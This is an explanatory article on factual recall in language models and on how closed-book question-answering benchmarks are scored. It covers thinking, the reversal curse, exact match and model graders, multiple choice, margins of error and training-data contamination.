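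Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for stored facts in the internal activity of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, and sampled 1,000 answers per question from each model. They then trained a simple classifier to judge from the internal activity whether a proposed answer was correct. They measured knowledge as the share of right-wrong answer pairs in which the right answer scored higher. On this measure, the classifier did 40% better on average than methods based on the models' output probabilities, though the advantage ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

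For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer first even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The researchers had to supply the missing answer, so this is also a test of recognition. But the test requires no source passage, and the result suggests that some stored information has almost no effect on what the model writes.

### What thinking adds

Thinking has an obvious use in mathematics, where an answer may take many steps. It is less clear why it should help with a question about who married whom. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested it on two of the question sets used for PaLM. These are percentages of correct answers:

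| Model | TriviaQA, no thinking | TriviaQA, thinking | Natural Questions, no thinking | Natural Questions, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 11.8 | 12.7 | 6.8 | 7.4 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 41.4 | 55.1 | 23.1 | 28.0 |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | 45.2 | 60.1 | 24.6 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | not given | 90.8 | not given | 57.0 |

Ma and Hewitt had another model extract the answer from each response and counted that answer as right if it contained a listed one. This is slightly more lenient than exact match, so GPT-5.2's 90.8% is not directly comparable with PaLM's 81.4%. Adding an instruction to think step by step raised the scores by another 0.8 points on average, which suggests that the models did not make the best use of thinking by default.

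In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated what the extra text does. They used models whose thinking can be switched on and off without changing the parameters. They tested the models on SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 difficult factual questions, and on 1,000 questions from EntityQuestions about the same four kinds of facts as in *Inside-Out*.

Their main measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If n samples contain c correct ones, the standard estimate is

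pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 5 correct answers among 100, pass@1 is 5% and pass@10 is about 42%. A high pass@k at large k means that the correct answer is within the model's reach, but a user who asks once gets the accuracy of pass@1. Lucky guesses also add up over many samples, especially when the answer is a year and only a few are plausible.

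Thinking raised pass@k for all three models on both question sets, often by more at large k. It nearly doubled some scores for Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters on SimpleQA Verified. If thinking only helped the model choose more reliably among answers it already gave fairly often, the advantage should shrink as k grows. Questions labelled as requiring reasoning or several steps did not benefit more than simple ones, although there were only 97 of them. The gains therefore seem to come mostly from better recall.

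Thinking may help a model recall facts because every extra token gives the network another round of computation. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy was higher with this filler than without thinking, at 0.262 compared with 0.206 on SimpleQA Verified and 0.554 compared with 0.457 on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the length mattered. On SimpleQA Verified, longer filler helped up to about 2,000 tokens and then became less useful.

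With its real thinking, Gemini scored 27.9% and 56.9% on nearly the same questions. Filler therefore produced most of the gain in accuracy for a single answer, even though it contained no information. It fell further short of real thinking on pass@k, where the content of the thinking seems to matter more.

The content of a model's thinking often consists of related facts. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking switched off, Gemini gave a wrong name. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and reached the correct answer, Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues extracted such facts from the thinking, removed any statement that linked the answer to the question, and gave the rest to the model with thinking switched off. The model then named Birendra, but when given filler text of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

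Over the full question sets, these lists of facts recovered most of the improvement in pass@k. Some lists still mentioned the answer in another context, which could have made the task easier. When the researchers deleted every mention of the answer, the benefit shrank, but the facts still helped clearly more than filler. The effect resembles recite-and-answer, except that here the model produces the helpful text without demonstrations.

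However, a model can also recall false facts while thinking, and its final answer is then less likely to be correct. Gekhman and colleagues checked the recalled facts with a search tool. On SimpleQA Verified, the final answer was correct in 41.4% of cases when all the facts were true and in 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Hard questions lead to more errors in both the thinking and the answer, so these differences exaggerate the harm done by false facts. The researchers therefore compared attempts at the same question. They plotted each question's accuracy with false facts against its accuracy without them, and fitted lines with slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where 1 would mean no effect. But some questions had as few as ten attempts in a group, and the resulting random error in the accuracy without false facts would flatten the line even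 if false facts did no harm. The effect is probably real, but much smaller than the first comparison suggests.

Choosing only attempts where every fact in the model's thinking was true would have raised accuracy on SimpleQA Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%. Checking the facts requires a search tool, and a system with search could look up the answer instead. Training models to recall only true facts in their thinking would be more useful.

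The benefit may also depend on training. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking helped models trained for it answer a larger share of questions correctly in nearly all of eight attempts. More varied answers alone could not explain this gain. Gemma 3 had no such training and wrote out its reasoning only when prompted to. When it did, it more often gave at least one correct answer but was less often correct every time.

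### The reversal curse

Some facts are easy for a model to recall in one direction and hard in the other. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) give the example of Tom Cruise and his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. GPT-4 could name her when asked who Cruise's mother was, but could not name him when asked who her son was. They asked it for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it answered correctly 79% of the time. Given those parents' names, it identified the celebrity child only 33% of the time.

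The web has much more text about Tom Cruise than about his mother, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of direction. Berglund and colleagues therefore invented people and fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about them, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". They used 30 facts in each order, with 30 paraphrases of each fact, and tested the model with new wordings.

| Order in training | Accuracy in the same direction | Accuracy in the reverse direction |
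|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |

The model was trained on statements that gave a name and then a description. When it was given only the description, it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one. The training set also included other facts in both orders, but the model did not learn from them to reverse the rest. It could reverse a statement in its prompt, however, so it was capable of the necessary logic.

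Left-to-right prediction may explain why a model trained on "A is B" can fail to retrieve A when given B. Training on that sentence raises the probability of B after A but doesn't train the model to predict A from B. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) describes a proof that, in a simplified one-layer network, the forward probability approaches 1 while the reverse probability never rises above chance. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports controlled experiments in which training on both orders made accuracy almost equal in the two directions.

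Calderon and colleagues reach a different conclusion from their WikiProfile results, that models have the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one. GPT-5 answered 82.9% of direct questions about encoded facts and 74% of reverse ones. In multiple choice, however, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. Thinking reduced GPT-5's gap between the two directions from 9 points to 2, which partly supports their conclusion.

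But a model can pass the multiple-choice test with only the forward association. If the question asks which band Paterson formed and one option is Love and Money, the model can start from the band's name and check whether it leads to Paterson. A model that thinks before answering can do the same by proposing several bands and checking each one. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) gives further reason for doubt. It studied training methods that reduce the reversal curse and found little evidence of a single representation that works in both directions. The networks seemed to store each direction separately, and they needed training in which they had to predict the missing name.

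The two accounts are consistent if "stored" means stored in a particular direction. A model that has seen a fact in only one order may be unable to answer the reverse question directly, but it can use the stored fact once the answer appears as an option or in its own thinking. Large models have also seen many facts in both orders, which may be why GPT-5's difference was only 9 points while GPT-3's was almost total on the invented facts. So a wrong answer to a reverse question is poor evidence that the model lacks the fact in its usual order.

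### Training a model to recall

Reinforcement learning can improve recall even when the model answers without thinking first. The model tries a question several times, a grader marks the answers, and the training program makes the correct ones more probable and the wrong ones less so. Yang and colleagues applied this to factual questions and removed every test question about a fact that appeared in the training questions, so any gain had to come from facts already in the parameters. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 30.2% to 46.4% on Natural Questions and from 63.5% to 69.9% on TriviaQA. Ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers slightly lowered both scores.

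Before the training, the models answered each question 128 times. Of the questions they had at first answered wrongly, the training corrected about 52% of those with 9 to 16 correct samples, but only 6–13% of those with none. One or two attempts after training were often as good as 16 or 32 before it, but with 256 attempts the models without this training did nearly as well as the trained ones. The training had mainly raised the probability of correct answers that the models already produced occasionally.

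A model graded these answers, so the gains can't come simply from matching the listed spellings. The models may still have learned what level of detail the question writers wanted, which could be one reason Natural Questions improved most. But this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because training on one question set also improved scores on others, except SimpleQA.

Ma and Hewitt used similar training on reasoning models. GPT-OSS's score rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on TriviaQA and from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions. Its reasoning did not look noticeably better to a human reader, and in many of the newly correct cases the answer just appeared earlier in the reasoning.

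Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters gained 13 to 17 points on Natural Questions from the training without thinking. PaLM scored 36.0% without any such training, so it probably had many more of the answers stored in its parameters than it gave. On SimpleQA, however, Yang and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in any of the three main models they tested. All three had scored below 6% before the training, so it had few correct answers to reinforce.

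## How answers are marked

PaLM's scores on the three question sets come from exact match, which compares strings of characters, so a model can recall a fact and still get no credit because of how it words the answer. Many newer tests use a second language model as the grader, and tests such as MMLU avoid the problem by giving the model a list of options. The choice of method can change a score by tens of points.

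### Exact match and token F1

Exact match ignores capitals, punctuation, articles and extra spaces. After this clean-up, an answer gets 1 point if it is identical to any listed answer and 0 otherwise.

Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Suppose the model's answer and a listed answer have m words in common after clean-up. Precision P is m divided by the number of words in the model's answer, and recall R is m divided by the number of words in the listed answer. Then

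F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If a question has several listed answers, the program keeps the highest F1.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* of a correct answer that these methods score too low. For the release date of a computer game, the listed answer is "8 September 2010" and the model's answer is "Amnesia: The Dark Descent was released on September 8, 2010." Clean-up leaves "amnesia dark descent was released on september 8 2010", which is not identical to "8 september 2010", so the exact-match score is 0. Three of its nine words match, and they cover the whole listed answer, so P = 3/9, R = 3/3 and F1 = 0.5. The wrong answer "8 September 2011" would get a higher F1 of 0.67, because it shares two of its three words with the listed answer.

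A looser rule, containment, counts an answer as right if it contains a listed answer. This suits models that write full sentences, but it also fails here because the day and month are in a different order. It can also accept a sentence that says the listed answer is wrong.

A model's score also depends on how many accepted answers the test lists for each question. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, counted an average of 13.7 in TriviaQA, 2.4 in WebQuestions and 1.2 in Natural Questions. So a model that could answer both sets equally well would lose more marks on Natural Questions than on TriviaQA.

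### Marking by hand

Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, had people re-mark the 1,490 different answers that twelve systems gave to 301 questions from Natural Questions. Two annotators judged each answer without knowing where it came from, and they could use a search engine. A third annotator judged the 202 answers on which they disagreed. The table shows five of the systems. InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, and the other three systems search Wikipedia.

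| System | Exact match | Human marking |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no demonstrations | 12.6 | 71.4 |
| InstructGPT, 64 demonstrations | 33.9 | 75.8 |
| DPR | 45.9 | 58.8 |
| FiD | 47.8 | 64.8 |
| EMDR² | 53.2 | 73.1 |

Scores for the 12 systems were 24 points higher on average under human marking than under exact match. InstructGPT came last by exact match, with or without demonstrations, but first by human marking when given demonstrations. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.23, where 1 would mean the same order.

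The first two rows also show the effect of demonstrations, which raised InstructGPT's exact-match score by 21 points but its accuracy by human marking by only 4. Most of the exact-match gain came from answers that were already correct and now had the expected form. The same is probably true of much of PaLM's 14.8-point gain on Natural Questions, though PaLM had no instruction tuning and may have had more to learn about the task from the examples.

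Adding InstructGPT's 42-point correction to PaLM's 36.0% would give 78%, while using Roberts and colleagues' correction for T5 would give a little under 60%. PaLM's true accuracy was probably between those figures, because InstructGPT tends to write longer answers than a purely pretrained model. A more precise estimate is hard to make without PaLM's answers.

Wang and colleagues had people mark the answers of five systems on a larger scale, and published the results as a data set called EVOUNA. They first removed questions whose answers change over time or whose listed answers were clearly wrong, which took out 16% of the Natural Questions items and 3% of the TriviaQA items. In the table, "automatic" means exact match for FiD (which here uses DPR to search) and containment for the other systems.

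| System | Natural Questions, automatic | Natural Questions, human | TriviaQA, automatic | TriviaQA, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD with search | 59.2 | 68.9 | 73.5 | 81.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.7 | 65.5 | 71.0 | 78.4 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 57.9 | 73.0 | 76.7 | 84.5 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 61.8 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 90.2 |
| Bing Chat | 65.4 | 79.9 | 81.6 | 89.6 |

ChatGPT-3.5 moved ahead of FiD on Natural Questions under human marking, but the order on TriviaQA stayed the same. Another table in the paper gives different human scores for some systems, including 63.0 instead of 73.0 for ChatGPT-3.5 on Natural Questions, so the change in order is less certain than the general rise in scores.

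These systems scored 7 to 8 points lower on TriviaQA under automatic marking than under human marking, and 10 to 17 points lower on Natural Questions. ChatGPT-4's scores on the two sets were 20 points apart when marked by containment and 11 points apart when marked by humans, so almost half of the 20-point gap came from the automatic marking. Automatic marking probably also widened PaLM's 45-point gap between the two sets.

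### Why correct answers fail to match

Kamalloo and colleagues sorted the 493 answers that people had accepted and exact match had rejected:

| Reason | Share (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning in different words | 50.3 | "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" and "B. R. Ambedkar" |
| Question with many possible answers | 20.6 | The United States Postal Service as an example of a government monopoly |
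| Different level of detail | 15.0 | "1960" and "July 4, 1960" for the 50th star on the US flag |
| Ambiguous question or wrong listed answer | 14 | "K'iche" listed as Mexico's largest ethnic group instead of "Mestizos" |

Longer lists of accepted answers would fix many of the first three kinds, but not the last. One question is about when the next episode of the television series *iZombie* airs, and the right answer depends on the day someone asks. Listed answers can also go out of date, so a model trained on newer text may lose marks for giving the current answer.

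Nearly all of exact match's errors are correct answers marked wrong. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) compared it with human judgments on 141 answers from two recent models. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers (42%) and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Containment rejected 19 correct answers but accepted two wrong ones. An exact-match score is therefore roughly a lower limit on the share of correct answers.

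Human marks also depend on the standard the markers use. For the question of where the greasers live in the novel *The Outsiders*, the listed answer is "Tulsa, Oklahoma". GPT-3.5 answered that they live in a poor part of town called the East Side. This is true in the story, but EVOUNA marks it incorrect because it does not match the listed answer. When Feng and colleagues had annotators check the facts, they estimated that about 30% of the sampled answers marked incorrect in EVOUNA were factually correct, while only about 4% of those marked correct were factually wrong.

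### Model graders

A model grader receives the question, the reference answer, the answer to be marked and instructions for marking it. In *Cortex* (2026), for example, the instructions are a few lines long, and the grader outputs A for correct, B for incorrect or C for no real attempt.

These three marks come from SimpleQA. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates them with a question about which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The reference answer is Wout Weghorst. A sentence that names him and gives the minutes of his goals is marked correct, although exact match would reject it. Containment would accept "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst", but SimpleQA marks that answer incorrect. "I don't know" is marked not attempted.

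Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers and disagreed with the grader on only two. In a second check, a person answered 1,000 of the questions, and the grader marked 56 of the answers incorrect. Of these, 15 were the grader's mistakes, 28 were due to faults in the questions or reference answers, and only 13 were the person's errors. The grader had wrongly rejected fewer than 2% of the correct answers, but these made up more than a quarter of the "incorrect" marks. As a model approaches a perfect score, a larger share of its apparent errors will be errors in the marking.

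Language models used as graders in 2023 had trouble with long answers. In Wang and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 marked FiD's short answers with 93.6% accuracy but Bing Chat's long ones with 69.5%. A second human grader was at least 95.5% accurate on every system's answers. GPT-3.5 accepted Bidhan Chandra Roy as the first chief minister of West Bengal when the reference answer was Prafulla Chandra Ghosh. Kamalloo and colleagues found 47 wrong answers from InstructGPT that contained unsupported claims. InstructGPT marked 30 of them as correct when used as a grader, and GPT-4 marked nine as correct.

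Newer models are much better at marking answers. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, had people mark free-form answers to difficult exam questions. Recent models given a reference answer agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, and even a model with 4 billion parameters came close. Without the reference answer, models did clearly worse, and more than 80% of the strongest models' errors were wrong answers marked as correct.

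Chandak and colleagues measured how closely language models agreed with a rule-based checker when marking answers to mathematics problems, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 without the reference answer and 0.98 with it. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with the reference answer, so comparing two answers is much easier than knowing the right one. For their comparison with people, they kept only questions with a single correct answer, which made the task easier than marking Natural Questions.

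*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports a similar benefit on 500 pairs. Balanced accuracy, the average of a grader's accuracy on right and wrong answers, was 0.919 with a reference answer and 0.645 with neither a reference nor background knowledge. Part of this advantage arises simply because a correct answer repeats the reference. The paper also found that a reference can make grading worse when it is only one of many acceptable outputs, as with summaries.

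### How far to trust the grader

Overall agreement rates can hide a large bias. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports that a grader and human raters agreed on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. The grader rejected an answer that people accepted in 10.8% of cases and did the reverse in 0.9%. GPT-4o would therefore score 62.1% if marked by this grader and 72.0% if marked by people. Other checks have found similar agreement, but their overall rates don't show how much the grader raised or lowered the scores. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), a GPT-4o grader agreed with one person on 90.2% of 235 answers and with another on 86.0%. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) gives a grader's accuracy as 92% on short answers and 94% on long ones.

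Feng and colleagues measured the two kinds of error separately on 384 EVOUNA answers that people had fact-checked. The model graders used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a 2026 model.

| Method | Credit given to wrong answers (%) | Credit withheld from correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1.0 | 82.1 |
| Token F1 | 6.9 | 66.6 |
| Containment | 5.8 | 28.4 |
| Model grader, correct or incorrect | 2.7 | 19.8 |
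| FactForm | 7.3 | 8.2 |

Exact match does so badly here because most of the answers came from chat systems that write full sentences. The ordinary model grader still failed to credit a fifth of the correct answers, mainly because it was given only the reference list, which was incomplete. FactForm, Feng and colleagues' own method, accepts answers that match the list and checks the rest against a note based on Wikipedia. It prepares the note from the question alone, so the answer being marked cannot influence the search. On answers that EVOUNA already marks correct, the ordinary grader was more accurate than FactForm, so checking against the note helps mainly when the list is incomplete.

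Marking numerical answers requires a rule for how close they must be to the reference answer. In one example from the SimpleQA instructions, which *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reproduces in part, 115k, 120k and 124k are correct and 113k is not. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) graded each answer ten times and read the ones whose marks varied most. One question asks how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour by 1913. The reference answer is 200, and a model answered 180. Haas, Yona and colleagues replaced the general rule with an explicit range for each numerical question, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score on the same 1,073 questions rose from 56.5 to 58.4.

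A grader can also rely on what it has learned instead of the reference answer. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* by replacing reference answers with wrong ones, then giving each grader one answer that matched the new reference and one that matched the original. A grader that follows its instructions should accept the first and reject the second. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about what it would get by rejecting every answer. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The accuracy of a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters fell to 49.3% with thinking turned off and to 85.2% with it on.

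When the replacement matched the grader's own answer, accuracy hardly changed, so the graders could follow the procedure. Worked examples and more detailed instructions did not solve the problem. Most tests have correct references, and with those, nearly all the graders in the main comparison were right more than 90% of the time. Overriding a wrong reference can even make a score more accurate, but the score then depends partly on the grader's own answers, and a grader that makes the same mistake as the model under test may mark it correct.

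### Multiple choice

Multiple-choice tests avoid most of these difficulties because the program only has to check which option the model picked. One of the best known is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which has four options per question and includes questions from exams for graduate school and medical licensing. Tay and colleagues give these results, with five demonstrations for each model:

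| | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0 |
| Average human rater | 34.5 |
| GPT-3 | 43.9 |
| Gopher | 60.0 |
| Chinchilla | 67.6 |
| PaLM 540B | 69.3 |

PaLM's 69.3% includes some lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses at random on the rest. Its score is then

score = k + (1 − k)/4,

which gives k = 0.59 for PaLM. The real number of questions it could have answered without options may be lower still, because a model that can rule out two options has a 50% chance on the remaining two.

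The options may also contain clues. Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question, and it scored 39% on new MMLU items. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, it scored 41%, compared with 10% for guessing. GPT-4 wrote many of the extra wrong options, which may have made them easier to spot. PaLM had no such training and saw only five demonstrations, so it probably used fewer of these clues.

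The same questions can be scored more strictly. One method shows the model each option separately and requires it to accept the right one and reject all the others. Another, called cloze scoring, shows the model only the question and picks the option whose text the model assigns the highest probability. Chandak and colleagues measured how well ordinary multiple choice and these two methods agreed with whether a 7-billion-parameter model could solve the same mathematics problems without options. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement was 0.26 for ordinary multiple choice, 0.43 for separate options and 0.07 for cloze scoring. Ordinary multiple choice erred mostly by giving credit for problems the model could not solve without the options.

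Removing the answer options lowered scores by more than 20 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and changed the ranking of several models. But more than half of the original exam questions were unusable without their options, because they were too vague or had several right answers. PaLM's 69.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, is therefore not comparable with its 36.0% on Natural Questions, where it had to produce an answer that matched one on a short list.

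### The margin on a score

Even with perfect marking, a score depends on which questions happen to be in the test. If the questions are a random sample from a large stock of similar ones, and a model gets a share p of n questions right, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The 95% margin of error for PaLM's few-shot score on Natural Questions is 1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64/3,610) = 0.016, or 1.6 points either way. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions.

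| Score (%) | Questions | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 36, PaLM on Natural Questions | 3,610 | 1.6 |
| 22.6, PaLM on WebQuestions | 2,032 | 1.8 |
| 72, a recent model on SimpleQA Verified | 1,000 | 2.8 |
| 75.8, InstructGPT with human marking | 301 | 4.8 |

InstructGPT led EMDR² by 2.7 points in the human marking, or about eight questions, so its first place is uncertain. Its 42-point gain is far too large to leave the same doubt about its rise from last place.

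The margin of error for the difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. U-PaLM's few-shot lead over PaLM on Natural Questions was 4.1 points with a margin of error of 2.2, so it is unlikely to be chance. Its one-shot lead was 1.4 points with a margin of 2.1, so it may or may not be chance.

Comparing the models question by question can be more precise, because both answered the same questions and only those that one got right and the other got wrong affect the difference. If there are d such questions out of n, the margin on the difference is about 1.96 × √d / n. If PaLM and U-PaLM differed in this way on 400 questions (an invented number), the margin would be 1.1 points, and the one-shot lead of 1.4 points would be just large enough to count as real. Readers can't calculate this from published totals, which is a good reason for researchers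 to release the individual answers.

These margins of error don't account for mistakes in marking. A test with ten times as many questions would cut PaLM's margin on Natural Questions to about half a point, but exact match would still mark about the same share of its correct answers as wrong.

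## When the test is in the training data

Even perfect marking can't show where a correct answer came from. A model may give the right color for John Wilkes Booth's hair because its training data included an article about him, and closed-book tests are meant to measure that kind of knowledge. The training data may instead have included a web page that prints the test question with its answer, which is called contamination. A fine-tuned model may also have been trained on a slightly reworded version of the test question, if the data set has near-copies in its training and test parts.

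A model that learns a fact from a copy of a test question may really know that fact. But the 3,610 test questions of Natural Questions matter only as a sample of the many questions people might ask. If a model has seen some of them in training, its score overestimates how well it would answer the others.

### Test questions that repeat training questions

Lewis and colleagues measured how much the test questions in TriviaQA, Natural Questions and WebQuestions repeat the official training questions. The dataset creators had split each set at random into training and test questions, and no question appears word for word in both.

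The first comparison covered only answers. After the usual clean-up, a program checked whether any accepted answer to a test question was also an accepted answer to a training question. It found a match for 63.6% of the test questions in Natural Questions, 71.7% in TriviaQA and 57.9% in WebQuestions. A shared answer does not show that the questions match, because many different questions have the answer "David Bowie".

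Programs could not reliably judge whether one question paraphrased another, so people made these judgments. Lewis and colleagues drew 1,000 test questions from each set. For each one, a program listed up to 50 training questions with the same or an overlapping answer, and three expert annotators looked for paraphrases of the test question. When two people marked the same 100 questions, they agreed on 93. The annotators found a paraphrase in the training set for 32.5% of the test questions from Natural Questions, 33.6% from TriviaQA and 27.5% from WebQuestions.

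In a sample of 100 of these pairs, 81 differed by only one or two words. For example, the test question "who played pink in pink floyd the wall" is paired with the training question "who played pink in the movie the wall". Only five pairs required real understanding. In one, the test question asks which North Sea island St Aidan and St Cuthbert lived on, while the training question describes Aidan's monastery and mentions a folk-rock band named after the island.

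Lewis and colleagues then scored several systems separately on repeated and new questions. These are exact-match scores on Natural Questions:

| System | All questions | Question repeated | Only the answer repeated | Answer not in training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD, with search | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| T5, 11 billion parameters | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
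| Lookup program | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

Lewis and colleagues fine-tuned BART, a smaller closed-book model, on the training questions. It scored 26.5%, slightly lower than the lookup program, which only returns the answer to the most similar training question. BART's score is therefore hardly evidence of knowledge from pretraining.

If a share c of the questions repeats training questions, and a system gets a fraction r of those and a fraction a of the others right, then

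score = c × r + (1 − c) × a.

For T5, c is 0.325 and r is 0.772, so a is about 0.17. About 70% of T5's correct answers were to repeated questions, and it answered only about one in six of the other questions correctly. The same calculation gives 42% for FiD, so the advantage of search grows from 15 points to 25 when the repeated questions are removed.

Repetition explains only part of the difference. People tend to ask again about popular subjects, and T5 would probably have done better than average on those questions even if it hadn't trained on them. Common answers, such as countries and public figures, nearly always occur somewhere in a large training set, so the questions in the last column have rarer answers, which models recall less well anyway.

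In *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?*, Wang, Liu and Zhang (2021) tested BART on questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, with the passages removed. Only about 1% of these test questions repeat a training question. BART scored 1.5%, compared with 23% to 30% on the three usual test sets. Some SQuAD questions may be unclear without their passage, which would lower the score. But BART had apparently learned little more than a list of likely answers. On WebQuestions, 604 of its 609 correct answers were also answers in the training set, and the other five combined words from training answers and the question.

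### What few-shot testing avoids

GPT-3 and PaLM had no fine-tuning on these training questions. The only ones they certainly saw were the demonstrations in the prompt, and those rarely repeat the test question. About 1,170 Natural Questions test questions have near-copies among the 79,168 training questions, with an average of 2.8 copies each. With 64 demonstrations drawn at random, the expected number of test questions with a copy in the prompt is

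1,170 × 64 × 2.8 / 79,168 ≈ 2.6.

Two or three questions out of 3,610 can change the score by less than a tenth of a point. The risk is much greater when a program picks the training questions most similar to the test question, as Gao and colleagues did with Llama 2. Nearly a third of the test questions have a near-copy in the training set, which the program can pick along with its answer.

PaLM and T5 have similar overall scores on Natural Questions. Tay and colleagues report a few-shot score of 36.0% for PaLM, *LLaMA* lists 39.6% for PaLM with 64 demonstrations, and T5 scored 36.6%. But T5's accuracy on questions it had not practiced was only about 17%. If PaLM's pretraining text contained no copies of the questions, its score should also hold for new questions of the same kind, and PaLM would be more than twice as accurate as T5 on them.

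That condition may not hold. All three data sets were available online before Google trained PaLM, and the TriviaQA questions originally came from public quiz websites. A large web crawl could therefore include some of the questions with their answers, from both the training and test parts.

### Checking GPT-3's training text

Brown and colleagues tried to remove the test questions before they trained GPT-3. Their program looked for runs of 13 words that a test example shared with a training document, then deleted each run together with some of the text around it. It ignored runs that occurred in more than ten documents, most of which were common phrases or legal boilerplate. But a bug made the program fail on long documents such as books, and training the model again would have cost too much. They instead measured the effect of the remaining overlap in four steps:

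1. Choose a number of words, N, for each test set. N is the length of the set's shorter examples (the 5th percentile), but at least 8 and at most 13 for ordinary text. It was 8 for WebQuestions, 10 for TriviaQA and 11 for Natural Questions.
2. Search the training text for every run of N words in each test example, ignoring capitals and punctuation, and flag the example if there is a single match.
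3. Score the model on the unflagged examples, which form the "clean" subset.
4. Compare this score with the score on the whole set. If the clean score is more than 1% or 2% lower, the model may have memorized some of the flagged examples.

The results for the closed-book sets were:

| Question set | Questions | Flagged | Score on all | Score on flagged | Score on clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
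| TriviaQA | 7,993 | 1,390 | 71.2 | 70.8 | 71.3 |
| WebQuestions | 2,032 | 428 | 41.5 | 41.6 | 41.5 |
| Natural Questions | 3,610 | 52 | 29.9 | 32.7 | 29.8 |

The TriviaQA result is the most informative. The difference between its scores on flagged and clean questions has a margin of error of about 2.6 points. If the two groups are equally hard, training on the matching text raised the score on flagged questions by about 2 points at most, and the overall score by less than half a point. On Natural Questions, the score for the 52 flagged questions has a margin of error of 13 points either way, so that comparison shows almost nothing about the effect of matching text.

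The program can flag an example even if the training data doesn't contain the answer. On three reading-comprehension tests, it flagged more than 90% of the examples. In every match that Brown and colleagues inspected, the training text contained the source passage but not the questions and answers. False alarms like these make contamination look more common than it is and make any effect of real contamination look smaller.

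The clean subset can also be easier or harder than the rest. On DROP, one of the reading-comprehension tests, GPT-3 scored 36.5 overall and 29.5 on the 6% of examples that were clean, although no question or answer had leaked. The clean examples were probably harder. If the flagged examples were harder instead, memorized answers could raise the score on them and hide a real leak.

Comparing models of different sizes helps distinguish memorized questions from easy ones. GPT-3 scored 3 points lower on the clean part of PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, than on the whole set. A model 25 times smaller showed a similar drop. Since small models memorize much less, Brown and colleagues suspected that the flagged questions were just easier, but they couldn't prove it and marked the PIQA result with an asterisk.

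### Copies in other words

Matching runs of words misses most rewordings. The two questions about who played Pink share a run of only four words, so even the shortest setting, eight words, would not match them. The clean subset therefore still contains questions the model has effectively seen, which raises the clean score and makes contamination look less important than it is.

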